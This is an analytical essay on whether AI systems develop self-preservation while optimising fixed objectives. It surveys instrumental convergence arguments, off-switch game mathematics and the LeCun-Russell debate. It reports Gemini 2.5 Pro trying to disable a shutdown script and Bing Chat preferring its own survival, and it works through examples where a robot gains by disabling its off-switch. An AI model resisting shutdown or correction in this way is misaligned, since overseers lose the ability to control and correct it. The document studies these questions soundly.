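# Does self-preservation emerge in AI systems as a byproduct of optimising a fixed objective?

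## What self-preservation and a fixed objective mean

Self-preservation in an AI system is behaviour that keeps the system running, or keeps people from replacing or altering it, whatever its cause. The question is whether it can arise in a system that developers optimised for some other purpose, such as predicting text or solving maths problems. Some researchers expect it to, because a system that lasts longer does better on almost any objective. Others think that acting on this fact takes a resource-intensive ability that training does not select for, and that animals struggle to stay alive because natural selection favoured that behaviour.

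Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, fetched maths problems one at a time by running a command, under instructions to submit all its answers at the end. When it fetched the third problem, a message told it that the next fetch would shut it down, which would prevent it from submitting anything. The model went straight on to the next fetch in only 7% of 1,000 runs. Mostly it tried to submit early, save its results or read the scripts behind the commands. When the researchers told it beforehand that a shutdown message might come and that it must comply, the figure rose to 84%, but in some of the remaining runs the model tried to disable the shutdown script by removing the script's permission to run.

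Disabling the script is clearly shutdown resistance, meaning action by an AI system that prevents or delays its shutdown. Saving the answers is a less clear case because, although it briefly delays the shutdown, a system with no stake in its own future might do it too, just as a clerk might save a file before a power cut.

### Four explanations for the same behaviour

A system with survival as a final goal would pursue it for its own sake, so it would resist shutdown even after its work was finished and it had nothing else to gain by staying on. Google DeepMind tested this by sending the shutdown message only after the model had submitted its answers, and Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. This is evidence against a strong final goal of survival in Gemini, although the researchers allow that it could have a mild preference that their set-up is too noisy to detect. The model's written reasoning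 also suggests that it often took the shutdown notice for part of a puzzle, so the test may not have posed a believable threat.

Survival can also be an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps with something else. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) gives the example of a chess program whose only purpose is to win, but which would still have reason to avoid being shut down mid-game. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general version, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. Self-preservation is the standard candidate. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes Bostrom's statement of the thesis and then criticises it. The thesis concerns only whether these things are useful, and leaves open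 whether any particular system will pursue them.

It can be hard to tell from the outside whether an agent pursues survival as a final goal or an instrumental one, because both kinds of agent may produce much the same sequence of actions, as Altman (2026) points out in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*. The obvious test is to make survival useless for the agent's other goals and see whether it still resists shutdown. In the discussion under Google DeepMind's post, one participant distinguished a narrow form of instrumental self-preservation, in which a shutdown happens to block the task at hand, from a general form, in which training leaves a model inclined to preserve itself whatever it is doing. Another participant thought this distinction made little difference to the danger, since a system that works out afresh in every session that staying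 on is useful will behave much like one that carries the inclination from session to session.

A model can resist shutdown out of a trained habit of finishing tasks, without any thought of survival. Palisade Research, the lab that devised the original version of the maths test, suggested in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that models learn during training to get round obstacles to their objectives. A model rewarded for completing thousands of problems may treat a shutdown notice like another error message, without weighing the consequences. If told that another machine would finish the remaining problems, a model that wanted them solved could accept the shutdown, whereas one acting from habit might carry on.

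Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, trace self-preserving behaviour to imitation. A language model is first trained to predict the next word in human writing, which is full of people who fear death and fictional machines that turn on humans to save themselves. Given a suitable conversation, the model continues as one of these characters. Microsoft's Bing Chat reportedly told a user that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. On the role-play account, the system was producing what a character in that position would say and had no agenda behind the words. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models that had not yet been trained with rewards, and they were unsure how well the account applies to models that have. They also don't find the account very reassuring, because once a system can send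 email or use a bank account, a role-played instinct for survival can do as much harm as a real one.

Survival can be a goal, whether final or instrumental, only for a system with agency, which is the capacity to pursue goals over time by choosing actions for their expected consequences. Habit and imitation don't require agency, so a system without it could still resist shutdown and be hard to switch off. Resistance in an experiment is therefore not by itself evidence that training has produced an agent. The causes may also combine, as when a model takes the idea of sabotage from fiction and uses it to complete a task, and existing experiments separate them poorly. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covers two studies of self-preservation and concludes that their evidence cannot yet distinguish an instrumental goal from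 simpler patterns triggered by the test scenarios.

### What there is to preserve

An animal that avoids death protects its body, but a language model has no equally obvious boundary. When it produces the word "I", it could be referring to the abstract model (a network design plus its weights, the numbers that training sets), the process running in a data centre, the one instance of that process serving a particular user, or a single conversation that the user can drop and resume. Shanahan (2025) lists these candidates in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* and denies that anyone has to choose among them. If a chatbot says "I will improve by learning from this exchange", the "I" must refer to something that extends beyond the conversation. If it says "I" while denying that it made a remark in another chat window, the word must refer only to the current conversation. Chalmers, in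 *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues for one answer, a virtual entity tied to a conversation's thread of memory.

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) specified what would end each of five candidates for a model's "self". The conversation is a sixth candidate, and each of the six would need a different kind of protection.

| Candidate self | What ends it | What would protect it |
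|---|---|---|
| Running process | The process stops, even if someone replays its contents later | Keeping this process going; a copy is no help |
| Conversation | Its record and saved state disappear | Storing the record for a later restart |
| Weights | No copy of those exact numbers remains | A copy on any other machine |
| Model family | No version or successor remains | Further development of the line |
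| Goal | No system pursues it any longer | Any capable system with the same goal |
| Preferences | Nothing has those dispositions any longer | Passing them on, or blocking retraining that would change them |

Whether an event destroys an AI system therefore depends on what counts as the system. Switching off a server ends the running process but leaves the weights intact wherever copies exist. Retraining without a backup destroys the old weights, though users may notice only that the service has improved. A system that identified with its goal could accept even its own deletion, so long as a successor took over the goal.

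Hao and Ho then tested whether the reading affects behaviour. They trained five openly available models further on short question-and-answer exchanges, 1,200 for each reading, that stated what "I" refers to and when it ends. They filtered out anything that expressed a preference or an intention. Then they asked each model to approve or reject a proposal to end one thing, such as the weights, while everything else, including task performance, stayed the same. Models trained to identify with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the same models without the extra training. The increase was 52 points for the running process, 27 for the model family, 24 for preferences and only 8 for the goal. Resistance to losing things the models had not been trained to identify with fell more often than it rose. When an identical copy was to take over the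 work, models that identified with their weights approved their own shutdown 74% of the time, compared with 18% when the replacement was an unrelated model.

These results are multiple-choice answers to hypothetical proposals, from one training run per model and reading, so they may not predict what a model would do with real access to its own files. But they make it risky to speak of a single survival drive that a system either has or lacks. For each reading, training on 1,200 short exchanges about identity was enough to shift the resistance from one object to another, and nothing in that extra training rewarded survival.

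### Which objective is fixed

A fixed objective is a measure of success, such as the score in a game, that people set in advance and do not revise while the system pursues it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes the standard model of AI as one in which systems are "designed to optimize a fixed, known objective". He thinks this model is increasingly untenable because people can rarely specify what they want completely and correctly. Fixing the objective matters for self-preservation because, if designers later want to switch the system off, the objective does not account for that unless they included it at the start.

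With a language model, "the objective" could mean the training signal, the instruction or the learned goal. The training signal is the loss or reward that determines how the model's parameters change. The instruction is what a user or developer types when the model is in use. In Gemini's case, it was to fetch the problems and submit the answers. Training was over by then, so the training signal was no longer changing the model. The learned goal is what the trained system pursues, if it pursues anything. Nobody writes it down, so researchers have to infer it from behaviour.

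The goal a model learns can differ from its training signal. Suppose a coding model is rewarded for the number of tests its program passes. It may have learned to write working programs, or it may have learned to make tests pass by any means, including copying the expected outputs into the code. Both approaches earn the same reward whenever they pass the same tests. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the general point that rival predictions about what powerful systems will want share one justification, which is that each motivation would lead to behaviour that scores well in training. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* sorts the possibilities into systems that seek reward or influence for its own sake, systems that seek influence as a means to some almost arbitrary long-term goal, and systems with a patchwork of narrower habits. Only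 some of these motivations would give a system a reason to protect itself, and a high training score does not show which ones it has. So a fixed training signal does not guarantee that the trained system has a fixed goal, or any goal at all.

### How training works

Most training uses gradient descent, which changes each parameter by a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the error is (w − 3)² and the parameter w is 5. The slope is 4, so a step of one tenth of the slope brings w to 4.6, and the next step brings it to 4.28. Training a large model repeats this with billions of parameters at once.

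In reinforcement learning, the training signal is a reward for what the system does, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. A model might attempt the same equation fifty times, and training then raises the probability of the kinds of attempt that reached the right answer. A policy is the rule that maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. "Brake when the light is red" is a very simple policy. An episode is one complete run from start to finish, such as a single game of chess. If training adds up reward only within an episode, a shutdown after the last move does not reduce the total.

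Theorists usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes. Each consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of every next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that, given the current state, earlier states make no difference. Thorstad describes a variant by the philosopher Elliott Thornley in which someone will press a shutdown button with probability g if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can also lower that probability to f, or raise it to h by pressing the button itself.

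The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step from now counts relative to the same reward now. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. If a system receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, its discounted total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). That is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, so an immediate and permanent shutdown loses ten times as much reward at the higher value. At γ = 0 only the present step counts, so a later shutdown makes no difference.

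Natural selection changes a population through heritable differences in survival and reproduction. If some bacteria in a colony tolerate an antibiotic better than others and pass that tolerance to their daughter cells, they leave more descendants under treatment, and tolerance spreads. Fitness is the expected contribution of copies to later generations, so staying alive adds to fitness only to the extent that it leads to more copies. Plain gradient descent instead repeatedly adjusts one set of parameters, with no population or offspring.

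### Three questions in one

According to Thorstad, the usual argument is that staying in operation would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals, so agents with those goals are likely to pursue self-preservation and therefore to avoid shutdown. He objects that showing self-preservation is useful doesn't show that agents are likely to pursue it without further assumptions, because an agent may have several goals, and one of them, such as respecting what people want, may conflict with self-preservation.

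Whether survival would serve a given objective is a separate question from whether training will produce an agent that acts on that advantage. The first depends on the objective and the environment, and researchers can partly answer it with mathematics, without examining any trained system. The second depends on the training signal, the data and the resources agency requires. For example, a chess engine would win more games if nobody ever unplugged it, but a program that only searches through board positions has no move that could prevent someone from unplugging it.

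Natural selection is an optimising process, and it has produced animals that work hard to stay alive. What we can infer from this about AI systems depends on how much of that behaviour came from copying and inheritance.

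## The view that staying in operation helps with almost any goal

Researchers who expect machines to protect themselves usually start from a goal and ask what would help an agent achieve it, rather than argue from the example of animals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) made this argument with a chess-playing robot, which he picked because its goal is simple and seems harmless. He warned that without special precautions the robot would resist shutdown, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

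Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a game-playing robot with a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome. Only wins against good players earn points. The robot can't win if it is unplugged, so a future in which that happens scores very low. If it always picks the action with the highest expected score, it will therefore try to stay plugged in. If it believes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill him, since nothing in the utility function counts against murder. The same reasoning favours hardening its body, storing its data in several places and guarding against intruders. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

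Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a more general version and avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. People don't have a drive to file tax returns, but they usually file them because not filing causes trouble that interferes with other things they want. An AI system could value its own survival in the same way. If its goal extends into the future, it can often make success more likely by still being around to act, so it has a reason to survive even if its designers gave it no concern for its survival. In his full statement of the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom also infers that because some things help with most goals, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

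*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) credits Stuart Russell with a short version of this argument: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". On a lecture slide, Russell spells out the robot's reasoning: it must fetch the coffee, it can't do that if it's dead, and therefore it must disable its off-switch.

### What the argument assumes

All three versions rely on the same four premises:

1. The agent has a goal that reaches into the future.
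2. The agent is less likely to achieve the goal if it is off.
3. The agent knows this.
4. The agent can do something to stay on, and doing so costs less than it gains.

If all four hold, an agent that chooses the best means to its goal will act to stay in operation. The agent doesn't need to fear death or have an evolutionary history, and the argument applies whether its goal is to fetch coffee or play chess.

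Bostrom supports the premise about knowledge by saying that, other things equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) makes the stronger claim that powerful systems will tend to become rational in the economist's sense. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards. A system that can modify itself has an incentive to remove such flaws, and in the limit it behaves as if it maximises expected utility. Bostrom doubts that this pressure is strong in general, because an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it doesn't expect anyone to exploit them. The argument for self-preservation probably doesn't need full rationality anyway, since a system can be confused about many things and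 still work out that it can't play chess while it is off.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering a cup of coffee and nothing for anything else, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected reward is 0.95 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. The robot therefore gains 0.05 by disabling the switch, and should do so only if the effort lowers its expected reward by less than that. A detour to the switch that spills the coffee one time in ten would not be worthwhile, because it lowers the expected reward by 0.1. After the delivery, the robot has no more reward to lose, so disabling the switch has no benefit.

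Suppose a machine receives a reward of 1 at every step while it runs, with a 1% chance of permanent shutdown after each step. If its discount factor is γ, its expected discounted total is 1/(1 − 0.99γ), because each step of delay multiplies a reward's expected value by γ for discounting and by 0.99 for the chance that the machine is still running. If the machine removes the risk of shutdown, the total rises to 1/(1 − γ).

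| Discount factor | Total without protection | Total with protection | Gain | Steps worth giving up for protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50.25 | 100 | 99% | 34 |
| 0.95 | 16.81 | 20 | 19% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9.17 | 10 | 9% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 1% | 0 |

The last column assumes that the machine gets no reward while it works on its protection and that someone may still shut it down in the meantime. A machine with a discount factor of 0.99 should spend up to 34 steps on protection. At 0.9 it shouldn't spend even one, although it would still take protection that required no steps.

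The proportional gain equals pγ/(1 − γ), where p is the chance of shutdown at each step and γ is the discount factor. It grows with the risk and with how much the future counts, but it doesn't depend on what the reward is for, so a longer-lived machine does better whether it proves theorems or packs boxes. The gain is zero if there is no risk of shutdown, if only the present step counts, or if the machine has no further reward to collect. Bostrom similarly allows that a very high discount rate would discourage an agent from investing in new technology. Protection can also make the machine worse off. If its reward at each step were −1 instead of 1, then at a discount factor of 0.99 protection would lower its total from about −50 to −100, and it would do better to let the shutdown happen.

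Even Thorstad, a critic of the argument, describes a simple case in which an agent benefits from running longer. The agent collects coins on a grid that holds two of them, and the game ends after two moves unless it steps on a button that adds three more. With the extra moves it can collect both coins, and Thorstad notes that standard reinforcement learning often produces agents that press the button. He thinks agents often should prefer longer runs because they can use the time to keep doing something useful.

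### The 2019 exchange

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public Facebook thread in which Yann LeCun, Tony Zador and Stuart Russell argued about the coffee robot. LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, had posted an article he wrote with Zador, a neuroscientist. They argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate, and that AI never had to evolve a survival instinct.

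Russell answered with a Markov decision process in which the agent is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A "human" has some chance of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The optimal policy is to press the button, however small the chance, and Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation". He is right about the case he describes, but the result holds for very small chances only if pressing the button doesn't itself reduce the agent's reward. If pressing it delays the coffee by one step and the discount factor is 0.99, the chance of shutdown has to exceed 1% before pressing is worthwhile.

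LeCun replied that once the robot has brought the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and you can turn it off. This agrees with the first worked example, where preventing shutdown is worth nothing after delivery. Bostrom had already considered an agent with a similarly limited goal, making 32 paperclips. It could then use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent keeps going as long as it has nothing better to do. Likewise, if the coffee robot assigns a probability of 0.001 to having delivered the wrong cup and still being able to correct the mistake, staying on is worth up to 0.001 to it. That is a weak motive, and even a small penalty for continuing to run would remove it. LeCun's reply therefore works for tasks that end cleanly or agents that are penalised for running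 time, but not for a machine that keeps receiving rewards.

He also said that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones. For an agent that maximises expected reward, the strength of an instrumental goal depends on how much is at stake. The coffee robot's motive to stay in operation is worth only 0.05, while the machine with a discount factor of 0.99 stands to lose about half of its possible reward.

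LeCun mainly replied that designers would add safeguard terms to the objective. He compared leaving them out to building a car without brakes, and thought nobody clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would be stupid enough to omit them. In the coffee example, a penalty of 0.06 for disabling the switch would be enough. In the second example, the penalty would have to be about 50 at a discount factor of 0.99, so designers can't choose its size without knowing how much future reward is at stake. They would also have to specify what to penalise, because a penalty for touching the switch doesn't cover hiding from the person who wants to press it or talking that person out of it. Richard Mallah, another participant, said that there are too many such caveats to write each one into an objective, and that commercial pressure would push companies to release systems before getting the safeguards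 right.

Russell answered that people already build machines with badly chosen objectives, such as social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to an extremely powerful platform that reached billions of people every day. He added that the platform was presumably still optimising some fixed objective, inside a corporation that maximises profit, so "we cannot switch it off". This is good evidence that competent designers choose bad objectives, but weaker evidence about self-preservation, because the people who keep a corporation running have their own reasons to do so.

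LeCun concluded from the Facebook case that people must be able to update objectives when problems appear. He thought this would be easier with machines than with people, since engineers can modify a machine directly. But the argument that predicts self-preservation also predicts that a system will resist alteration. Omohundro's chess robot would resist an attempt to make it also play checkers, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom considers preserving one's final goals in a sense more fundamental than survival, because a software agent can change bodies or copy itself but needs its future versions to share its goals. People can therefore update a system's objectives only if it lets them or is too weak to stop them.

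Zador objected that a robot that attacks people risks retaliation, and that people might build guard robots. He added that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off-switch. Russell replied that Zador had changed the problem, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. Zador is still right that resistance can backfire. If attacking its owner gives the robot a 10% chance of being switched off, the robot delivers the coffee 90% of the time, compared with 95% if it does nothing. The robot therefore has a reason to avoid risky kinds of resistance, but easy or hidden kinds, such as quietly making a backup copy, may still be worthwhile.

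LeCun also doubted that the argument described any existing system. Developers trained the AI systems of 2019 in advance, and the systems then carried out their tasks without consulting the objective, so they couldn't devise new strategies for achieving it. Russell thought it was enough to ask what would happen if developers kept to the same general approach and made the systems more capable. Some current systems come up with new steps while they work, as Gemini did when it tried to remove a shutdown script's permission to run, but that doesn't show that they are pursuing an objective.

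Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who moderated much of the thread, thought the disagreement was mainly about whether people can deal with badly specified objectives. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not willing to take the remaining risk. The researcher Alex Turner, in a review on his site TurnTrout, thought both sides were confused. He argued that they should have been discussing how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a system learns to seek power, given some view of which objectives the system is likely to have. Turner later proved theorems about when seeking power is optimal.

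### Russell's remedy

Russell proposed that we stop giving machines fixed, known objectives. *The Off-Switch Game* applies this idea to a robot that is meant to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose the robot estimates that its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 1 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −2. If it disables the switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If it leaves the switch alone, the person will stop the plan when it is bad, and the expected value is 0.8. Letting the person decide is still better if the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, with an expected value of 0.74.

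Uncertainty about the reward would not be enough to make a robot leave its off switch alone. An agent in an ordinary Markov decision process can replace an uncertain reward with its average and behave exactly as before. Uncertainty matters in the off-switch game because the robot can learn something about what the person wants from the person's decision. If the robot is already certain that the plan is worth 1, leaving the switch to someone who errs 5% of the time gives 0.95 and disabling it gives 1, so the robot does better by disabling it, as in the coffee robot's case. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a related result. The robot never disables the switch if the human is perfectly rational, but if the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

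### Goals that survival does not serve

Some goals give an agent no reason to survive. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, concedes that the argument fails for "perverse" goals such as turning yourself off, but considers these irrelevant to most real systems. More commonly, an agent with a short task has no reason to survive once the task is over. Gemini complied with shutdown after it had submitted its answers, as the coffee example predicts, but a system with no goals would also have complied.

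Shutdown also matters less to an agent if something else will finish the job. Suppose a second robot would deliver the coffee 90% of the time if the first were switched off. Preventing shutdown is then worth only 0.005, a tenth of its earlier value. If the replacement is better at the job, the first robot should prefer to be replaced. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes an extreme case in which the weaker of two AI systems with the same goal destroys itself so that the stronger one can take control. Omohundro still expects most copies to protect themselves, because each is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. His reason is good when an agent doesn't know what will replace it, but much weaker when it can check that the replacement is identical.

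The philosopher Maarten Boudry offers a different counterexample in the discussion of his Human Progress essay, *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*. He describes an intelligent killer drone instructed to find its target and blow itself up, and asks where its instinct for self-preservation could be. A reader replied in the comments that the drone is self-preserving until it reaches the target, since it can't do its job if it explodes on the way. Boudry answered that the drone merely executes a strategy with constraints. He said it wouldn't care if someone overruled the instruction and switched it off, and that it has no underlying drive that could spread to other situations.

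The drone shows that a capable agent need not value survival for its own sake, but Omohundro and Bostrom never claimed otherwise. On their account, the drone has reason to stay in operation until it destroys its target, just as the coffee robot has reason to stay in operation until it delivers the coffee. If the drone earns a reward of 1 for destroying the target and faces a 5% chance of recall on the way, blocking the recall raises its expected reward by 0.05. Boudry is right that a drone which only steers towards its target will never act on that incentive. However, he assumes that a more capable drone would still treat its instruction as something its operators can cancel, and whether it would depends on the goal its designers or training gave it. The drone loses nothing by accepting a recall if its goal is "destroy the target unless recalled", but it fails if it is recalled when its goal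 is simply "destroy the target".

### Agents with several goals

In the examples so far, the agent has one goal, or one kind of reward. Thorstad objects that real agents may have several goals, some of which favour accepting shutdown. Bostrom's inference that many agents are likely to protect themselves therefore depends on assumptions about which goals agents have, how much weight they give each one and how they settle conflicts between them.

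Omohundro's account allows for conflicting goals. If designers want their chess robot to play checkers too, it needs a way to choose between the games, and a utility function provides one by valuing both on the same scale. Suppose the coffee robot counts disobeying its owner as a loss of 0.3. Disabling the switch would gain it only 0.05, so it leaves the switch alone, as Thorstad's objection suggests it might. But if the robot has ten deliveries to make, each worth 1, and the 5% risk of shutdown comes before the first, shutdown would prevent all ten. Disabling the switch would then gain it 0.5, which is more than the 0.3 loss, so the robot disables it.

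The best reply to Thorstad is that most goals an agent might have require it to do something, so adding more of them usually gives it more reason to avoid shutdown. Only a few goals, such as obeying the owner, give it a reason to accept shutdown. Those few have to outweigh all the others combined, so a safeguard that is strong enough for a small job may be too weak for a large one.

The reply assumes that the robot adds everything up on a single scale. If it ranked obedience strictly above coffee, no number of deliveries could justify disobedience. Francesca Rossi suggested something like this in the 2019 thread, saying that designers should give a machine priorities as well as a task, so that it understands that coffee isn't worth a human life. But an agent that puts obedience above everything else may spend all its time checking that it has understood its orders. Drawing an agent's goals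 at random doesn't settle the matter either, although Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that even randomly selected desires create some biases, including one towards preserving those desires.

Thorstad adds that if a person urgently asks a system to stop, the request is evidence that something will go badly wrong if it continues. A system that cares about people should take that evidence into account, and may then prefer to shut down even if it would otherwise have preferred to keep running. He compares this with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found in the street but drops it when he tells it to. *The Off-Switch Game* relies on the same reasoning. Both arguments depend on the system caring what people want. A robot that is certain its only objective is to get coffee learns from the request only that someone is about to press the button.

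## The view that agency is costly and training does not ask for it

The argument that staying on helps with almost any goal assumes an agent that already has a goal. Some critics reply that agency is so hard to produce that ordinary training won't create it. Others say that training never rewards a system for staying on, so even a very capable system need not try to stay on. The two objections are independent, and recent progress in AI has weakened the one about agency much more.

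### Drexler's argument about what training selects

Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, that training doesn't reward AI systems for their own continued existence. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, and an organism that can't maintain itself leaves no descendants, so everything an animal can do evolved to serve survival and reproduction. AI developers instead select parameters that reduce error on training tasks, network designs that learn efficiently, training procedures that reliably produce useful systems, and data that lead to the behaviour they want.

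Drexler also doubts that there is always a lasting "self" for a survival drive to protect. One product may use dozens of models, each for a brief task. Copies of a deployed system can pool their experience through shared updates, so what they learn outlasts any particular copy. He thinks training by default produces "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or role.

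He accepts that the arguments for instrumental convergence are correct given their conditions, but he complains that people forget one condition, that the system acts on final goals and doesn't merely reason about them. *Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk* follows Gallow in distinguishing usefulness from pursuit, much as Thorstad does.

Drexler accepts that self-preserving behaviour can still arise, for instance through reinforcement learning, imitation of human text or a design that maintains a goal over time. He calls this "contingent agency" and thinks developers can prevent it by changing the training or the design. A drive that came with intelligence itself would be much harder to remove.

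He also argues that his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerously autonomous, while he needs only one workable alternative. His alternative copies how organisations handle large projects: some models draft plans, people choose among them, other models carry out tasks with limited authority and resources, and others check the results. If this works, it refutes the claim that capability always brings a drive to survive. It is much weaker as a forecast, because companies may not build their systems that way. Someone who fears a single widely used autonomous agent also doesn't need to show that every capable AI would be like it.

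### Why agency looked out of reach

In an April 2023 post, *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer*, Sarah Constantin argued that to pursue a goal in the world, a system needs a model of that world that predicts the effects of its actions. She argued that knowing which things usually occur together is not enough for this, and that the system's goal also has to persist when its model of the world changes.

Suppose a controller keeps a fridge at 4°C by reading a sensor. If someone moves the sensor to a cold windowsill, the food will spoil while the sensor still reads 4°C. A system whose goal was to keep the food fresh would have to recognise that the reading no longer tracks the food, and then pursue the same goal using its new picture of the situation. Constantin thought nobody knew how to build a machine that could do this reliably.

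Self-preservation is highly demanding in this way because a system has to represent itself as something a person can switch off, recognise that being switched off would interfere with its goal, and retain both ideas as it learns more.

Constantin later withdrew much of her case in *Rethinking AI*. She now expected the industry to create machines that are intelligent in every sense that people are. She had assumed that researchers with unusual ideas wouldn't find funding and that AI-trained robots made no business sense, but then investors put $675 million into the robotics company Figure AI. She still believed that there was something special about agency, perhaps including awareness of one's own existence, and that the models of the time lacked it. She says she doesn't fully understand what this is, so it's hard to know which test a model would have to pass to prove her wrong.

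LeCun's version of this view was that the systems of 2019 didn't use their objective while they were running. He granted in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that machines could already invent strategies in games and simple simulations, but said they learned far too inefficiently for this to work in the real world. He and Zador wrote in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence and survival are "decoupled" in AI, so intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence brings a will to live, but it doesn't answer Russell's argument about the coffee robot.

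Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, argues in an interview on the podcast *The Inside View* that escaping human control is a specialised skill, so an AI that writes excellent code won't automatically be good at manipulating people. A system could therefore have a reason to avoid shutdown but lack the skill to do it. Richards starts from a theorem that no learning algorithm can outperform all others on every possible task. He admits that the theorem covers bizarre tasks nobody would want done, so it doesn't rule out a system that is good at most of the tasks people care about.

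*Response to Blake Richards* objects that a truly general system can acquire the skills it lacks. If it doesn't know how to predict protein structures, it can download AlphaFold, or read the literature and build its own program. Richards's argument therefore applies better to narrow tools than to systems that can learn new jobs. Some ways of avoiding shutdown, such as copying files to another server, are programming tasks anyway.

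The blog Deep Dish, whose author used to fear an AI catastrophe, ties agency to staying alive. On this view, an amoeba is an agent because it works to keep its internal state in order, even though it has almost no intelligence. A language model has no temperature or blood sugar to regulate, and its mistakes don't threaten its existence. The blog's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* adds that an agent needs a standing reward signal, a persistent state and a way to act on the world, but calls the whole view "a strong hunch".

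Under this definition, an agent must have something to lose as well as be able to choose actions for their expected consequences. A robot that skilfully pursued coffee but had no internal state to defend wouldn't count as an agent, yet it would still do better at getting coffee if it disabled its off-switch.

### What planning and long tasks cost

Planning takes computation. A system that compares every sequence of 10 steps, with 10 options at each step, must examine 10 billion sequences, whereas a habit needs no comparison. Real planners save work by ignoring unpromising options, but they still compute more than a system that just reacts. Deep Dish describes the usual ways of turning a language model into an agent, such as having it prompt itself repeatedly, as "monstrously inefficient".

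But training doesn't usually penalize the computation that agency requires. An animal's thinking uses energy from food, so wasteful thinking lowers its fitness. A standard language model performs roughly the same number of calculations for each word whether it is planning or reciting, and its loss measures only errors. Planning does take up parameters that could have stored something else, and developers pay for the extra words when a model reasons at length. The cost of computation therefore gives companies a reason to use simpler tools where they can, but the demands of planning only weakly steer gradient descent away from agency.

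Feedback on long tasks is scarcer. A model learning to predict text gets a correction for every word, or about 1,000 from a 1,000-word article, whereas a ten-hour coding project graded pass or fail gives it only one grade. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has only a 6% chance of containing a success, so most batches give training nothing to reinforce. Deep Dish contrasts this with AlphaZero, a game-playing program that could play itself enormous numbers of times and always got a clear result.

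Even when a grade arrives, the training algorithm must identify which earlier actions earned it, a problem known as credit assignment. Richards said that the systems of the time couldn't connect an action to effects that appeared a month later. He also mentioned *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which a player who moves at random dies constantly. Researchers at Uber got round this by letting their program return to a promising point and explore from there.

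Suppose one early choice in a long task raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%. Other factors also affect the result, so it takes about 400 attempts, half with each choice, to distinguish that difference from chance by the usual standard of two standard errors. If the choice raises the chance of success by only one percentage point, it takes about 40,000. Preventing shutdown can't raise the success rate by more than shutdown lowers it. So if shutdown causes 1% of attempts to fail, a system that learns only by trial and error will be very slow to discover that preventing it helps.

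Developers can provide more feedback by grading individual steps or asking another model which steps were useful. A model that has learned from human writing what a shutdown notice means also doesn't need 40,000 trials to find out. The argument from scarce feedback is therefore much stronger for systems that learn from scratch than for language models, which start out knowing a lot about how tasks fail.

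### What happens in a parameter update

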